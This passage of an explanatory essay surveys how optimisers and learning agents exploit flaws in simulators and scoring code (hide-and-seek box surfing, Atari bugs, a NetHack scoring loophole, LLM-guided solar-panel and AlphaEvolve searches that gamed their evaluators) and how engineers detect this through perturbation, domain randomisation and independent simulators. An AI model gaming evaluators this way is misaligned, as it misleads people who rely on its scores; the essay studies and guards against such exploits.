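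After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. Ten million games later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers were dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp to get onto the box, and riding it to the hiders' fort. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

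"Box surfing" works because an agent's movement command applies a force to its body whether or not it is touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grips it can therefore push itself along and move the box with it. A person on a crate can't do this, because they would have to push against the floor. The flaw was in how the designers built the agents. They left box surfing in the published environment and reported it as one of six stages of strategy.

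*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine learning, describes two more tricks from the same project. The earliest version of the arena had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. In response, the team enclosed the arena and penalised agents that went too far outside it. The hiders also learned to exploit an error in the contact physics by pushing a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which forced it through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach.

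A search for better solar panels at Google Research exploited a missing constraint and then a numerical error. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that arranges panels into a three-dimensional structure on a roof. They scored each structure with an optics simulator from a 2012 study. The early winners were about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air, which let light pass underneath. The simulator computed only light, so it did not penalize unsupported panels. The team's coding agent identified the problem and proposed a check that starts from the panels on the ground and moves from panel to panel through shared corners. If the check fails to reach every panel, the structure receives a heavy penalty.

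The next winners contained stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre across. The simulator finds shadows by tracing rays from sample points, and some rays passed through solid material at these tiny gaps and slivers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a similar problem with AlphaEvolve, which exploited evaluators that tested a condition, such as a function staying positive, only at separate points. Brenner and colleagues call both of their cases reward hacking. But real panels would fall and real slivers would cast shadows, so by the standard of the previous section the simulator was at fault. One repair was not enough, as with the carbon-energy model, which had a second loophole after physicists closed the first. Once the team dealt with both exploits, the best design with the same panel area as the 2012 study's "open cube" beat it by only 2.9%.

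Written rules can have gaps too, as the program Eurisko showed in 1981 when it won a wargame tournament with fleets built around them.

### Bugs and weak opponents in games

A team at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game *Q\*bert*, and the algorithm found two bugs. In one, which was already known, the player's character lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it and collected the points for killing the enemy. The game did not count this as a lost life, so the character could repeat the trick until the run reached its limit of 100,000 frames.

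The other bug was newly discovered. If the player completed the first level in a particular way, the game stayed on that level, the platforms blinked, and the score kept rising while the character wandered about. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. The best score by any algorithm rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug, even though people had played the game for decades. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) reports that a player trying to finish *Super Mario Bros.* as fast as possible found a glitch 40 years after the game's release.

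The points are real within the game, so this did not exploit the simulator. The score is misleading only as a measure of how well an algorithm learns to play the game as its designers intended, which is how researchers normally use Atari scores.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a previously undocumented bug in *Montezuma's Revenge*, another Atari game that researchers use as a test. In one room of each level, the character can jump from a rope towards a platform where a skull rolls back and forth. When the character touches the platform, it loses a key and gains a reward it should not get. Because the key in the first room eventually reappears, a program can fetch it and repeat the trick forever without exploring the rest of the game. The researchers left the game unchanged and made their program check for the trick by comparing the screen with an image of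 that room whenever it receives a reward.

Computer-controlled opponents also have weaknesses. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues at Electronic Arts looked for them in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. They trained a population of agents to score against the computer goalie and rewarded variety, because reinforcement learning tends to produce a single trick. One experiment found six ways to exploit the goalie, similar to those that human testers had found in hours of play. Simulated enemies in wargames can have the same kind of weakness. For example, the Red platoons in the Swedish battalion planner's battles never leave their assigned roads.

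### Faults in the surrounding software

A simulator usually runs inside other software that passes commands in and reads results out. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in *StarCraft II*, a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The computer scientist Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose steadily in early experiments, and the researchers assumed the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw the units running out of the area where the agents could control them. The game's built-in player, which was fairly good, then took over the units and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

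In a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin, programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry won after evolving to open with a move an enormous distance away. Opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which lost them the match. The move was legal, but it won only because of how the opponents stored the board.

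### How people noticed

Feldt was suspicious because the scores were too good for such a hard problem. This kind of check works only if someone knows beforehand roughly how hard the problem is and the exploit is large. He would probably have missed a flaw that made a braking system look 5% better.

Slow progress can also be a sign of a simulator bug. When David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a robot arm in a newly modified simulator, the search took five times as long as before. They watched the arm and found that the modification had disabled its main motor. To turn towards a distant target, the arm slowly bent its elbow away and whipped it back, so that its inertia swung the whole robot round. This bug made the task harder, but an unexpected change in training time could equally indicate a bug that makes the task easier.

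Reward alone often doesn't reveal an exploit. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, and a new trick by one side may have no clear effect on either score. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps, but box surfing only slightly increased box movement, so they still had to watch the games to learn what the agents were doing.

Even video may not show the cause. The false contacts that Zhou and colleagues found last for one physics step, between two frames, so a viewer sees a can fly out of a basket but not why. To find the cause, they replayed each run exactly and changed one physics setting at a time. When they made the engine remove overlaps more gently, many of the failed runs succeeded with the same recorded actions. This test is close to the third condition in the previous section, which is whether the result changes when someone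 corrects only the flaw.

Failure on hardware would be the most direct evidence of an exploit, but it led to none of these discoveries, most of which involved no real machine. A second simulator can sometimes substitute for hardware. For example, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports policies that fell in all 80 test runs in a physics engine, although the learned simulators they had trained in almost never predicted a fall.

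### Exploits that nobody noticed

Collections of anecdotes can't show how common exploitation is, since they contain only cases that somebody noticed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents 32 stories chosen from 90 submissions. Researchers had published few such stories before, because they tend to treat bugs as nuisances to fix and forget. Of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected, 16 were new. Neither collection counts the projects without exploits, or those in which researchers reported a planner's exploit as a success. OpenAI, in its post about hide-and-seek, says only that agents exploit the environment or the physics engine "quite often".

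Researchers also seldom take some measurements that would reveal an exploit. For example, a simulated hand might get an unrealistically firm grip by sinking its fingers into an object. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the field, almost nobody who trains such hands reports how far the hands sink into the objects they hold.

A flaw can also remain hidden until a better planner finds it. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, one standard task is to find a character called the Oracle several levels down, and earlier algorithms often failed at it. An agent whose training used a language model's judgement of what looks like progress succeeded 40% of the time. This surprised its developers, who looked at its games and saw that it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations, and every monster then changed its appearance at random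 on each turn. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code counted that as success. The mistake was in the scoring code rather than the game, but earlier algorithms had missed it, apparently because they did not explore well enough to find it. The same could happen with a simulator flaw, so the fact that weaker planners have not exploited a simulator is poor evidence that a stronger one will not.

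Estimating how often a flaw matters requires a record of every run, including successes. Zhou and colleagues have such a record for sudden ejections, which occurred in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers and in 12 of 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. No comparable figures exist for flaws that help a planner. Such flaws are probably harder to find, because people are more likely to investigate a failure than a success.

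## Changing the physics and testing again

People found most of the exploits above by noticing something odd, but a plan that exploits a small flaw may look normal. Engineers can test such a plan without knowing what the flaw is. They change the simulator slightly, perhaps by making the floor more slippery or the motors slower, and run the plan again. If the win depends on an exact error in the simulator, the plan should no longer win after the change.

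In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved neural-network controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across, in a simulator fitted to measurements of the real robot. When the simulator had no noise, one controller went round the arena endlessly by turning exactly ninety degrees every time. The real robot never responds exactly the same way twice, so its turns were slightly off and it eventually hit things. Adding a little noise to the simulator would have disrupted this route there too.

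The researchers compared three noise levels: none, the amount they had measured on the real sensors and motors, and twice that amount. At each level they ran the search five times for avoiding obstacles and five times for approaching a lamp. They then loaded the controllers onto the robot and marked, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The measured noise scored best on both tasks, averaging 8 for obstacles and 7.8 for the lamp, compared with 6.2 and 5.6 without noise and 6.8 and 5.4 with double noise. However, the marks were the researchers' own judgements, and there were only five runs per task at each noise level.

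Doubling the simulator's noise created a new exploit. One controller used two light sensors. When the robot faced the lamp directly, neither sensor received quite enough light to drive it forward. In the simulator, the noise kept pushing both readings over the threshold, so the robot advanced. The real robot jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the wall behind it.

Noise of this kind disturbs what a robot senses and does, but does not change the simulated physics. Since about 2017, roboticists have favoured *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's parameters, such as mass, friction and delay. They use it mainly in training, where making each practice run slightly different discourages the policy from relying on exact values. The same changes can also be used to test a finished plan.

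### Three assumptions behind the test

The reasoning from "the plan survived the changes" to "the plan will work" depends on three assumptions:

1. The changes reach the flaw, so a plan that relies on it loses its advantage.
2. The real world lies within the range of the changes.
3. A plan that would work in the world also survives the changes.

A bad plan can pass this test if the changes miss the flaw or if the range of physics tested doesn't include real-world conditions, and a good plan can fail if the changes also break working plans.

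Many changes to a simulator's physics don't affect the behavior a plan relies on. *Quantifying the Transferability of Sim-to-Real Control Policies* (Muratore, 2019) gives the example of a ball rolling down a slope, whose speed does not depend on its mass or radius. A plan that relies on the ball's speed will pass any number of tests with heavier or larger balls, even if the simulated slope is too steep. The energy of the simulated spring in the previous section grew by 25% at every half-second step. Making the weight 10% heavier reduces the gain only to 23%, so a planner could still exploit the free energy. Cutting the time step to a twentieth of a second reduces the gain to about 2.5% over the same half second. An engineer who varied the masses but not the time step would miss this flaw.

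Some flaws have no parameter to vary. In the convoy example, a programmer can change the weight of the trucks and the depth of the river, but the bed will stay hard in every version because the simulator has no rule for turning it to mud. Varying the aircraft's weight slightly would probably not have exposed the overflow in Feldt's arresting-gear simulator either, because every version would have stored the braking force in the same small space. Roboticists call such errors *structural*. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes them as the hardest to fix. It cites a 2018 project on a four-legged robot in which randomising the dynamics was not enough. The gaits worked on the real machine only after the team improved the simulated motors and randomised what was still uncertain.

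The range of values tested matters even when the simulator has the right parameter. The parcel robot's ramp beats the corridor when the chance of slipping is below about 0.24. An engineer who tried values from 0.05 to 0.15, on either side of the simulator's 0.1, would see the ramp win every time, although the real value was 0.4.

Nobody has a reliable way to choose the range. He and Xu report that roboticists still set ranges largely by trial and error. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used ranges meant to cover plausible variation broadly, without much tuning. Covering combinations of changes also takes many runs. Ten parameters with three values each make 59,049 versions of the simulator, but testers who change one parameter at a time can miss a plan that fails only when two change together.

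Widening the range until it surely includes the real world creates the opposite problem of rejecting sound plans, because few plans work under every condition. The tidal ford is a sound choice for a punctual convoy, but it fails as soon as a tester adds an hour's delay. In a real case described by Muratore, a policy trained on a single, carefully measured simulator learned to balance a ball on a tilting plate, but was sensitive to changes such as a different ball. Rejecting it for that sensitivity would have meant losing a policy that suited the device as it was.

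A tester can reduce such false alarms by varying each parameter only within its measurement uncertainty. A plan meant for Earth doesn't need to work under Martian gravity, for example. Running the reference plan through the same changes also helps. If both convoy routes lose three trucks in heavier rain, the loss isn't evidence of an exploit. But if the ford loses eight trucks and the highway loses one, the ford's advantage depended on something the rain changed, and the programmer should find out what.

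### Why the best score is too high

A planner's best score tends to be too high even if the simulator's errors are as likely to hurt a plan as to help it. Suppose the convoy planner compares three routes, each of which would really deliver 10 trucks on average. The simulator's score for each route has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one truck. No single score is biased, but the best of the three averages 10.85. The planner picks that route, and the commander expects almost one truck too many. The overestimate grows as the planner compares more routes. If they are all equally good, the best score averages 11.5 with 10 routes, 12.5 with 100, and 13.2 with 1,000.

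*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in the analysis of business and policy decisions. The inflation shrinks when the options really differ in value, because which option wins then depends more on its true value and less on luck. Some of the original figures came from a faulty simulation model, as Smith and Winkler reported in their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, but this pattern held in the corrected figures.

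A simulator flaw that favours a plan raises its score, just as a lucky error does. Averaging a million runs in one simulator will remove the luck but not the flaw. Averaging over many versions of the simulator removes more error, because errors that differ from version to version tend to cancel, but any error that all the versions share remains.

### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the inflation is for a planner that trains on randomised simulators. Let v be one version of the simulator, drawn at random from the chosen range, and let J(A; v) be the expected return of policy A in that version. The policy's average over the whole range is

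J(A) = E[J(A; v)].

A planner can't run every version, so it uses the average over n sampled ones:

Ĵₙ(A) = [J(A; v₁) + … + J(A; vₙ)] / n.

The *simulation optimisation bias* is the expected amount by which the best score on the sample exceeds the best true average:

bias = E[max Ĵₙ(A)] − max J(A),

where each maximum runs over all policies. The bias is never negative. The policy with the best true average is always among the planner's options, and its score on a sample is right on average. The planner passes it over only for a policy that scores at least as well on that sample, so the winning score can only be the same or higher.

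The *optimality gap* measures how far a particular policy C falls short of the best one:

G(C) = max J(A) − J(C).

The version that a planner can estimate from samples is

Ĝₙ(C) = max Ĵₙ(A) − Ĵₙ(C).

If nobody used the n versions to choose C, the estimated gap on average exceeds the true gap by exactly the bias. The estimate is therefore cautious, and it gets closer to the true gap as n grows.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a catapult. A person is about to be shot straight up, on Venus with probability 0.7 or on Mars with probability 0.3, and can adjust only how far the spring stretches. The aim is to fly as low as possible. With a stretch of θ metres, the height is

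h = k(θ − x)² / (2mg),

where m is the person's mass, set at 1 kilogram for simplicity. The stiffness k, the offset x and the gravity g depend on the planet. On Venus they are 3,000 newtons per metre, 1.5 metres and 8.87 metres per second squared. On Mars they are 1,000, 0.5 and 3.71. A stretch of 1.5 metres therefore gives no flight at all on Venus, but a flight of 135 metres on Mars. The best compromise is about 1.25 metres, which gives an average height of 30 metres.

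If the planner samples only two versions, both are Venus with probability 0.49. In that case, it chooses 1.5 metres and predicts a height of zero, although the true average for that choice is 40 metres. Over all pairs of samples, the planner's predicted height averages about 16 metres. The best true average for any setting is 30 metres, so the bias is about 14 metres.

With 30 samples, the bias falls to about 0.91 metres. Muratore and colleagues also shifted the planner's choice of stretch by a small random amount, to imitate a search that does not quite find the best setting. The resulting policy flew about 4.23 metres higher than the best possible one, and the estimated gap was about 4.97 metres. The difference of 0.74 metres only approximates the bias, because the figures come from 100 random repetitions.

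Sampling more versions reduces this bias but does not correct errors in the range of versions sampled. If the catapult actually stood on Earth, or its spring weakened when stretched too far, a million simulated launches on Mars and Venus would not reveal either error.

### Training until the gap is small

The bias itself is impossible to compute, since that would require the best policy over infinitely many versions. The SPOTA algorithm, which Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, introduced, instead estimates an upper limit on the optimality gap and keeps training until the limit is low enough. Each round has five steps:

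1. **Candidate.** The program samples a few versions of the simulator, five in the first round, and trains a policy on them.
2. **Reference policies.** It makes 20 copies of the candidate and trains each one further on its own fresh sample of versions. Each copy can specialise in conditions that the candidate has never met.
3. **Comparison.** The program runs the candidate and each reference on that reference's versions, with the same starting positions and sensor noise for both, and records how much more the reference scores. If a reference does worse than the candidate because its training went badly, the program tries the other references. If none of them beats the candidate, it records zero.
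4. **Confidence bound.** It resamples the recorded differences 1,000 times to find a limit that the true gap stays below with a probability of roughly 95%.
5. **Stopping rule.** If the limit is at or below a threshold chosen beforehand, the program returns the candidate. Otherwise it starts another round with more versions.

When specialists score much better than the candidate on fresh versions, the candidate has probably adapted too closely to the versions it trained on. The check takes a lot of compute because each round requires 21 training runs. If the specialists regularly fail to learn a good policy, their lead over the candidate looks small, and the candidate looks better than it is.

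Muratore and colleagues tried SPOTA on two laboratory devices, a ball-balancer, in which two motors tilt a plate to bring a ball to its centre, and a cart-pole, in which a motor drives a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. They randomised 21 properties of the ball-balancer, including friction, gravity and a delay of up to 60 milliseconds in the motor commands. Policies earn at most one point per step, over up to 2,000 steps on the ball-balancer and 2,500 on the cart-pole. Training stopped with limits of 46 and 55 points, just under the thresholds of 50 and 60.

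For comparison, they trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on a single simulator that used the manufacturer's values. These policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real devices they failed in 38 of 40 trials on the ball-balancer and all 10 on the cart-pole. The SPOTA policies succeeded in most trials without any training on hardware, and so did policies from EPOpt, which trains on the sampled versions of the simulator where the policy does worst.

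A perturbation test would have given some warning. When Muratore and colleagues changed one simulated property at a time, with 360 runs per setting, the PPO policies performed worse as the ball's mass, its friction or the motor delay moved away from the original values. The randomised policies kept their scores over a wider range. The researchers suspect that a wrong friction value explains the PPO failures on the ball-balancer, but they did not check.

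The cart-pole shows that varying a simulator's physics can miss a flaw that the simulator has no parameter for. All three kinds of policy had a larger reality gap there than on the ball-balancer, and the researchers blame the badly worn plastic gear that drives the cart along its rail. They had varied the gear's radius in simulation, and none of the policies was sensitive to it, but the simulator had no parameter for how the worn teeth gripped the rail. SPOTA's limit on the gap applies only to other versions of the simulator drawn from the same range, and Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that a real device is one of them.

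### Learning where the simulator is right

Jakobi went further in 1997 and proposed that enough randomness in the right places could hide everything a simulator gets wrong. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux object in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) that he gave no general method for choosing what to randomise or by how much, which is particularly hard to decide for a legged robot. Their *transferability approach* instead uses a few trials on the real robot to learn which plans the simulator predicts well.

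The experiment used a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers. Each gait's score was the distance it covered in 10 seconds. The best gaits from ten searches in simulation averaged 1,294 millimetres in the simulator but only 411 on the robot. These gaits relied on the feet slipping, which the simulator modelled badly.

With only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map nearly every gait, using 5,500 trials in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four separate regions of fast gaits. The real map had one main region, which partly overlapped one of those four. Many gaits in the overlap covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and in reality. A planner restricted to the overlap would have been safe, but simulated scores alone would not keep it there.

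In the transferability approach, the program runs some of the simulated gaits on a real robot and measures how far the robot's path differs from the simulated path. From these measurements it learns to predict the mismatch for untested gaits, using the distance covered in simulation, the average height of the body and the final heading. The search looks for gaits with both a high simulated score and a low predicted mismatch. Every 20 generations, the program tests the gait that differs most from the others on the robot, so a search of 200 generations needs only about 10 real trials.

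Gaits found this way covered nearly the same distance on the robot as in the simulator. They also went farther on the robot than gaits from any other method tested, including a search run entirely on the robot with 20 trials. Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting where a simulator fails is easier than building a better one. A program may need only a simple rule, such as marking any gait with very rapid leg movements as unreliable, and does not have to learn the physics of slipping.

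Unlike parameter changes, this method can detect a structural error, because it compares the simulator with the world and not with other versions of itself. But it requires trials, and it will sometimes avoid good plans. The search missed the best real gait, which covered about 1,500 millimetres. Mouret and colleagues expect the best solutions in reality to be finely tuned as well, so some may lie in the doubtful regions the method avoids.

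### Training with changes and testing with them

Domain randomisation varies the simulator during training to produce a better plan, whereas changing the simulator afterwards, with the plan fixed, is meant to test that plan. The same changes can't fully serve both purposes. If a planner has trained on friction values from 0.4 to 0.8, a good score across that range shows that the training worked. But it provides little evidence about flaws that every version shares, because the planner could exploit them in every version during training.

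SPOTA holds back some versions of the simulator from the candidate's training, but they come from the same range as the rest. This detects a policy that depends on the particular values it trained with. To detect a policy that exploits a flaw all the versions share, testers have to keep a whole kind of change out of training. They might let the planner train with varied masses and friction, then test its plan with a different time step or rule for how feet grip the ground. Once a planner has trained on those changes too, the testers need new ones.

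A finished plan usually loses some performance under any change, whether or not it exploits a flaw. In *NavRL++* (2026), researchers trained a robot to navigate among moving obstacles in a clean simulation and then introduced realistic disturbances one at a time. Every disturbance worsened the robot's performance, though further training with disturbances recovered much of the loss. Testers therefore have to decide before the test how large a loss counts as a failure, or they will suspect every plan.

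Training on a very wide range can also make a policy worse. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, trained policies to control a simulated pendulum and used a second simulator, with a hidden mass and rod length, in place of the real machine. Scores closer to zero are better. Policies trained on the engineer's initial guess scored −771. Training on every mass and length in a wide range that included the true values raised the score only to −749, a difference that could easily be chance. Estimating the values from ten measured runs of the hidden pendulum and training on those estimates raised the score to −344.

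Rizvi and Tomar explain that a policy able to handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre on each of them. They recommend measuring whatever can be measured and randomising only the rest. A tester can do the same, since measurements narrow the range of parameters over which a good plan needs to work. However, both simulators in this experiment used the same equations, so there was no structural error. Rizvi and Tomar expect a wide range to be more useful when no choice of parameters would make the simulator correct.

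### How well the changes predict results on hardware

Experiments with robot arms show that the choice of what to vary matters a good deal. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared five factors in the training simulations for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Varying all the factors together raised success on the real robot most, followed by varying the camera position and the height of the table. Varying only the background or the lighting helped less.

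Wider variation helps up to a point. In *AffordSim* (2026), a real robot arm had to pick up a banana from anywhere within a 10-centimetre window and put it on a plate. The best model succeeded in 1 of 10 trials after training with the banana in a fixed place, 3 after training with a 10-centimetre window, 5 with a 20-centimetre window and 4 with a 30-centimetre window. The drop from 5 to 4 is a single trial, and the wider windows also came with many more training examples, so the experiment doesn't show exactly where the benefit stops.

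Other researchers have made the same changes in a simulator and in the laboratory to see whether a policy's performance drops equally in both. *Colosseum V2* (2026), a set of test tasks for robot arms, overestimates how often weak policies succeed. On the line that best fits its results, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time on hardware succeeds 32% of the time in simulation. The simulator predicts relative losses better. When the researchers expressed each result as a share of the policy's success without any change, simulation and hardware differed by an average of 12.3 percentage points. At that accuracy, a simulated loss of 40 points probably reflects a real weakness, but a loss of 10 may not.

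A simulator can also rank policies correctly and still be wrong about what makes them fail. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) proposes a check for this. For each policy, the researchers rate every kind of change from 0 (least damaging) to 1 (most damaging), once in simulation and once on the real robot, and compare the ratings. If dim light is the most damaging change in simulation but does no harm in the laboratory, a policy's failure under simulated dim light is weak evidence.

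*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) gives the clearest figures on how well simulated passes and failures predict real ones. The researchers used a search to generate 60 disturbances for a navigating robot, ran each one twice in simulation, and compared the results with a physical robot. When the simulated robot left its permitted area, the real one did too in 58 of 61 comparisons (95%). When the simulated robot stayed inside, the real one still left in 28 of 59 (47%). Because the search targeted disturbances that cause failures, the real robot failed in 72% of all comparisons. A simulated pass therefore lowered the chance of a real failure only from 72% to 47%.

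These experiments test whether a disturbance has the same effect in the simulator as in the world. An engineer looking for an exploit instead needs to know whether failure in a changed simulator predicts failure in the unchanged world. The PPO policies on the ball-balancer and cart-pole suggest that it does, because they were sensitive to simulated changes and then failed on unaltered hardware. The policy that balanced the ball after careful measurement is evidence against this, because it was just as sensitive but worked on the device it was made for.

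## Running the plan in an independent simulator

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a physics engine computes contacts, advances time and models the motors in the same way however widely an engineer varies mass and friction. A simulator written by other people probably does at least some of this differently. A plan that wins because of a flaw in one simulator should lose its advantage in any simulator without that flaw.

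Suppose another team has built its own simulator of the convoy's route, with a riverbed that softens as trucks cross. The ford plan delivers 19 trucks in the original simulator but only 12 in the new one, while the highway plan delivers 16 in both. The staff can tell from the ford results that something is wrong, even if nobody had suspected the riverbed. But if neither simulator models the softening riverbed, the ford plan delivers 19 trucks in both, and the staff become more confident in a bad plan. The test is therefore less useful when the two simulators are more likely to have the same flaw.

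### Trying a policy in another physics engine

Many roboticists run this test before they use a real robot. *H2-COMPACT* (2025) trained a humanoid in Isaac Gym, which simulates many robots at once on a graphics card, then tested the policy in MuJoCo, which is slower but has a reputation for accuracy, and then on a Unitree G1 robot. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a software package for training walking robots, includes the same kind of check in its tools for putting a policy on hardware. In *GBC* (2025), a policy trained in Isaac Sim also controlled a simulated humanoid in MuJoCo, and the paper concluded that the policy had not overfitted to Isaac Sim. That conclusion is reasonable for flaws found only in Isaac Sim, but the policy could still rely on flaws that MuJoCo shares.

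Physics engines differ most when bodies touch, and have little room to differ about a body flying through the air. In the standard theory, solid bodies never overlap, they push on each other only while touching, and friction resists sliding up to a limit that depends on how hard they press together. Every engine relaxes these laws somewhere to save computation. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compares these shortcuts and finds that some can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

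*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) describes three engines that handle contact differently. Drake calculates the force from how deeply two bodies overlap and how fast the overlap is growing. MuJoCo solves an optimisation problem that loosens the link between force and distance, which can cause unphysical effects when something slips. Bullet treats bodies as rigid and repeatedly corrects each contact while holding the others fixed. A gait that relies on exactly how a foot slips in one engine will probably not work the same way in another.

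In *Bridging the Reality Gap* (2016), Eaton compared the results of such a test with results on a real robot. He evolved ball kicks for the Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot, in the simulator V-REP with the Bullet engine. The score rewarded kicking the ball far and staying upright. He then picked ten high-scoring kicks at random from one run and repeated them on the robot and in Webots, a simulator that uses the ODE engine.

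| In Webots | Kicks | On the real Nao |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | 4 stable kicks, 1 failure |
| Fell in one test, or wobbled badly | 3 | 1 effective but shaky kick, 2 falls |
| Unstable every time | 2 | 2 falls |

Half of the ten kicks worked on the robot, compared with four of the five that were stable in Webots. The sample is small, and Eaton ran the real kicks at reduced speed to protect the robot, which also made them more likely to work. He does not establish whether the failed kicks had exploited a flaw, but they may have. V-REP misplaced the centre of mass of some of the Nao's parts, and a search for a kick that balances on one foot could easily exploit that error.

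The kick that Eaton describes in most detail worked, but the robot was slightly unsteady as it came to rest. He suspects that the real floor's friction differed from the values in V-REP and Webots. If so, both simulators shared the error, and comparing them could not have revealed it.

### Separate authors, shared mistakes

This method assumes that separately written programs fail independently, an assumption software engineers have tested directly. Since the late 1970s, some of them have tried to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write their own versions of the same program and the programs' outputs are put to a vote. N-version programming relies on the same assumption. If two programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both fail on only one input in a million.

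Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked 28th program. Six of the programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in a thousand.

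If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on roughly 130 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. Programs from both universities had the same faults, so similar teaching at one university doesn't explain this. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them.

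Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and routine tests may catch one-off slips more easily than common misunderstandings. If the same is true of simulators, years of use will have removed many of the bugs found in only one engine but left the omissions that most engines share.

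The experiment used one problem and short programs (327 to 1,004 lines), and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other software. They conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of misstating what it did. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could show that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

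Simulators can share errors in more ways than the students' programs could, for example by using the same approximation of friction. On a uniform surface, the maximum friction is the same in every direction, so a diagram of the possible forces forms a cone. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART replace the cone with a pyramid, which biases friction towards the pyramid's corners. With a four-sided pyramid, the limit is up to 41% higher in some directions than in others. A robot could therefore gain grip by pushing its feet in a favourable direction in all four engines, including the two in Eaton's study.

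Some simulators share code. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, for example, so a policy that passes in both has been tested on only one physics engine. Simulators can also share data. A combat simulator that took its losses from the same Fort Leavenworth tables as the Swedish battalion planner would repeat any error in them, even if the two shared no code. Most simulators also leave out the same details, such as the drop in a battery's voltage under load, so a plan that needs full motor power throughout could win in nearly all of them.

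Writing another simulator from scratch is becoming easier. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with N-version programming again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. But the new simulator would probably be less independent than it looks if the same model wrote both, or if it was written from a description of the original. If that description doesn't mention mud, for example, the new simulator will probably also treat the riverbed as hard.

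### How often driving simulators disagree

The most detailed figures come from studies using driving simulators, in which researchers searched for situations where a car's software fails. A planner instead searches for plans that succeed, but either search can exploit a simulator flaw. A search for failures may return a crash that happens only because the simulated car steers badly, just as a planner may return a win that depends on a hard riverbed.

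In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, by running the same search in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In every scenario, one pedestrian crossed a straight road from the right, and the search could change only the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting point. They called a scenario unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi failed to detect them. The search produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, of which 229 were unsafe in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC.

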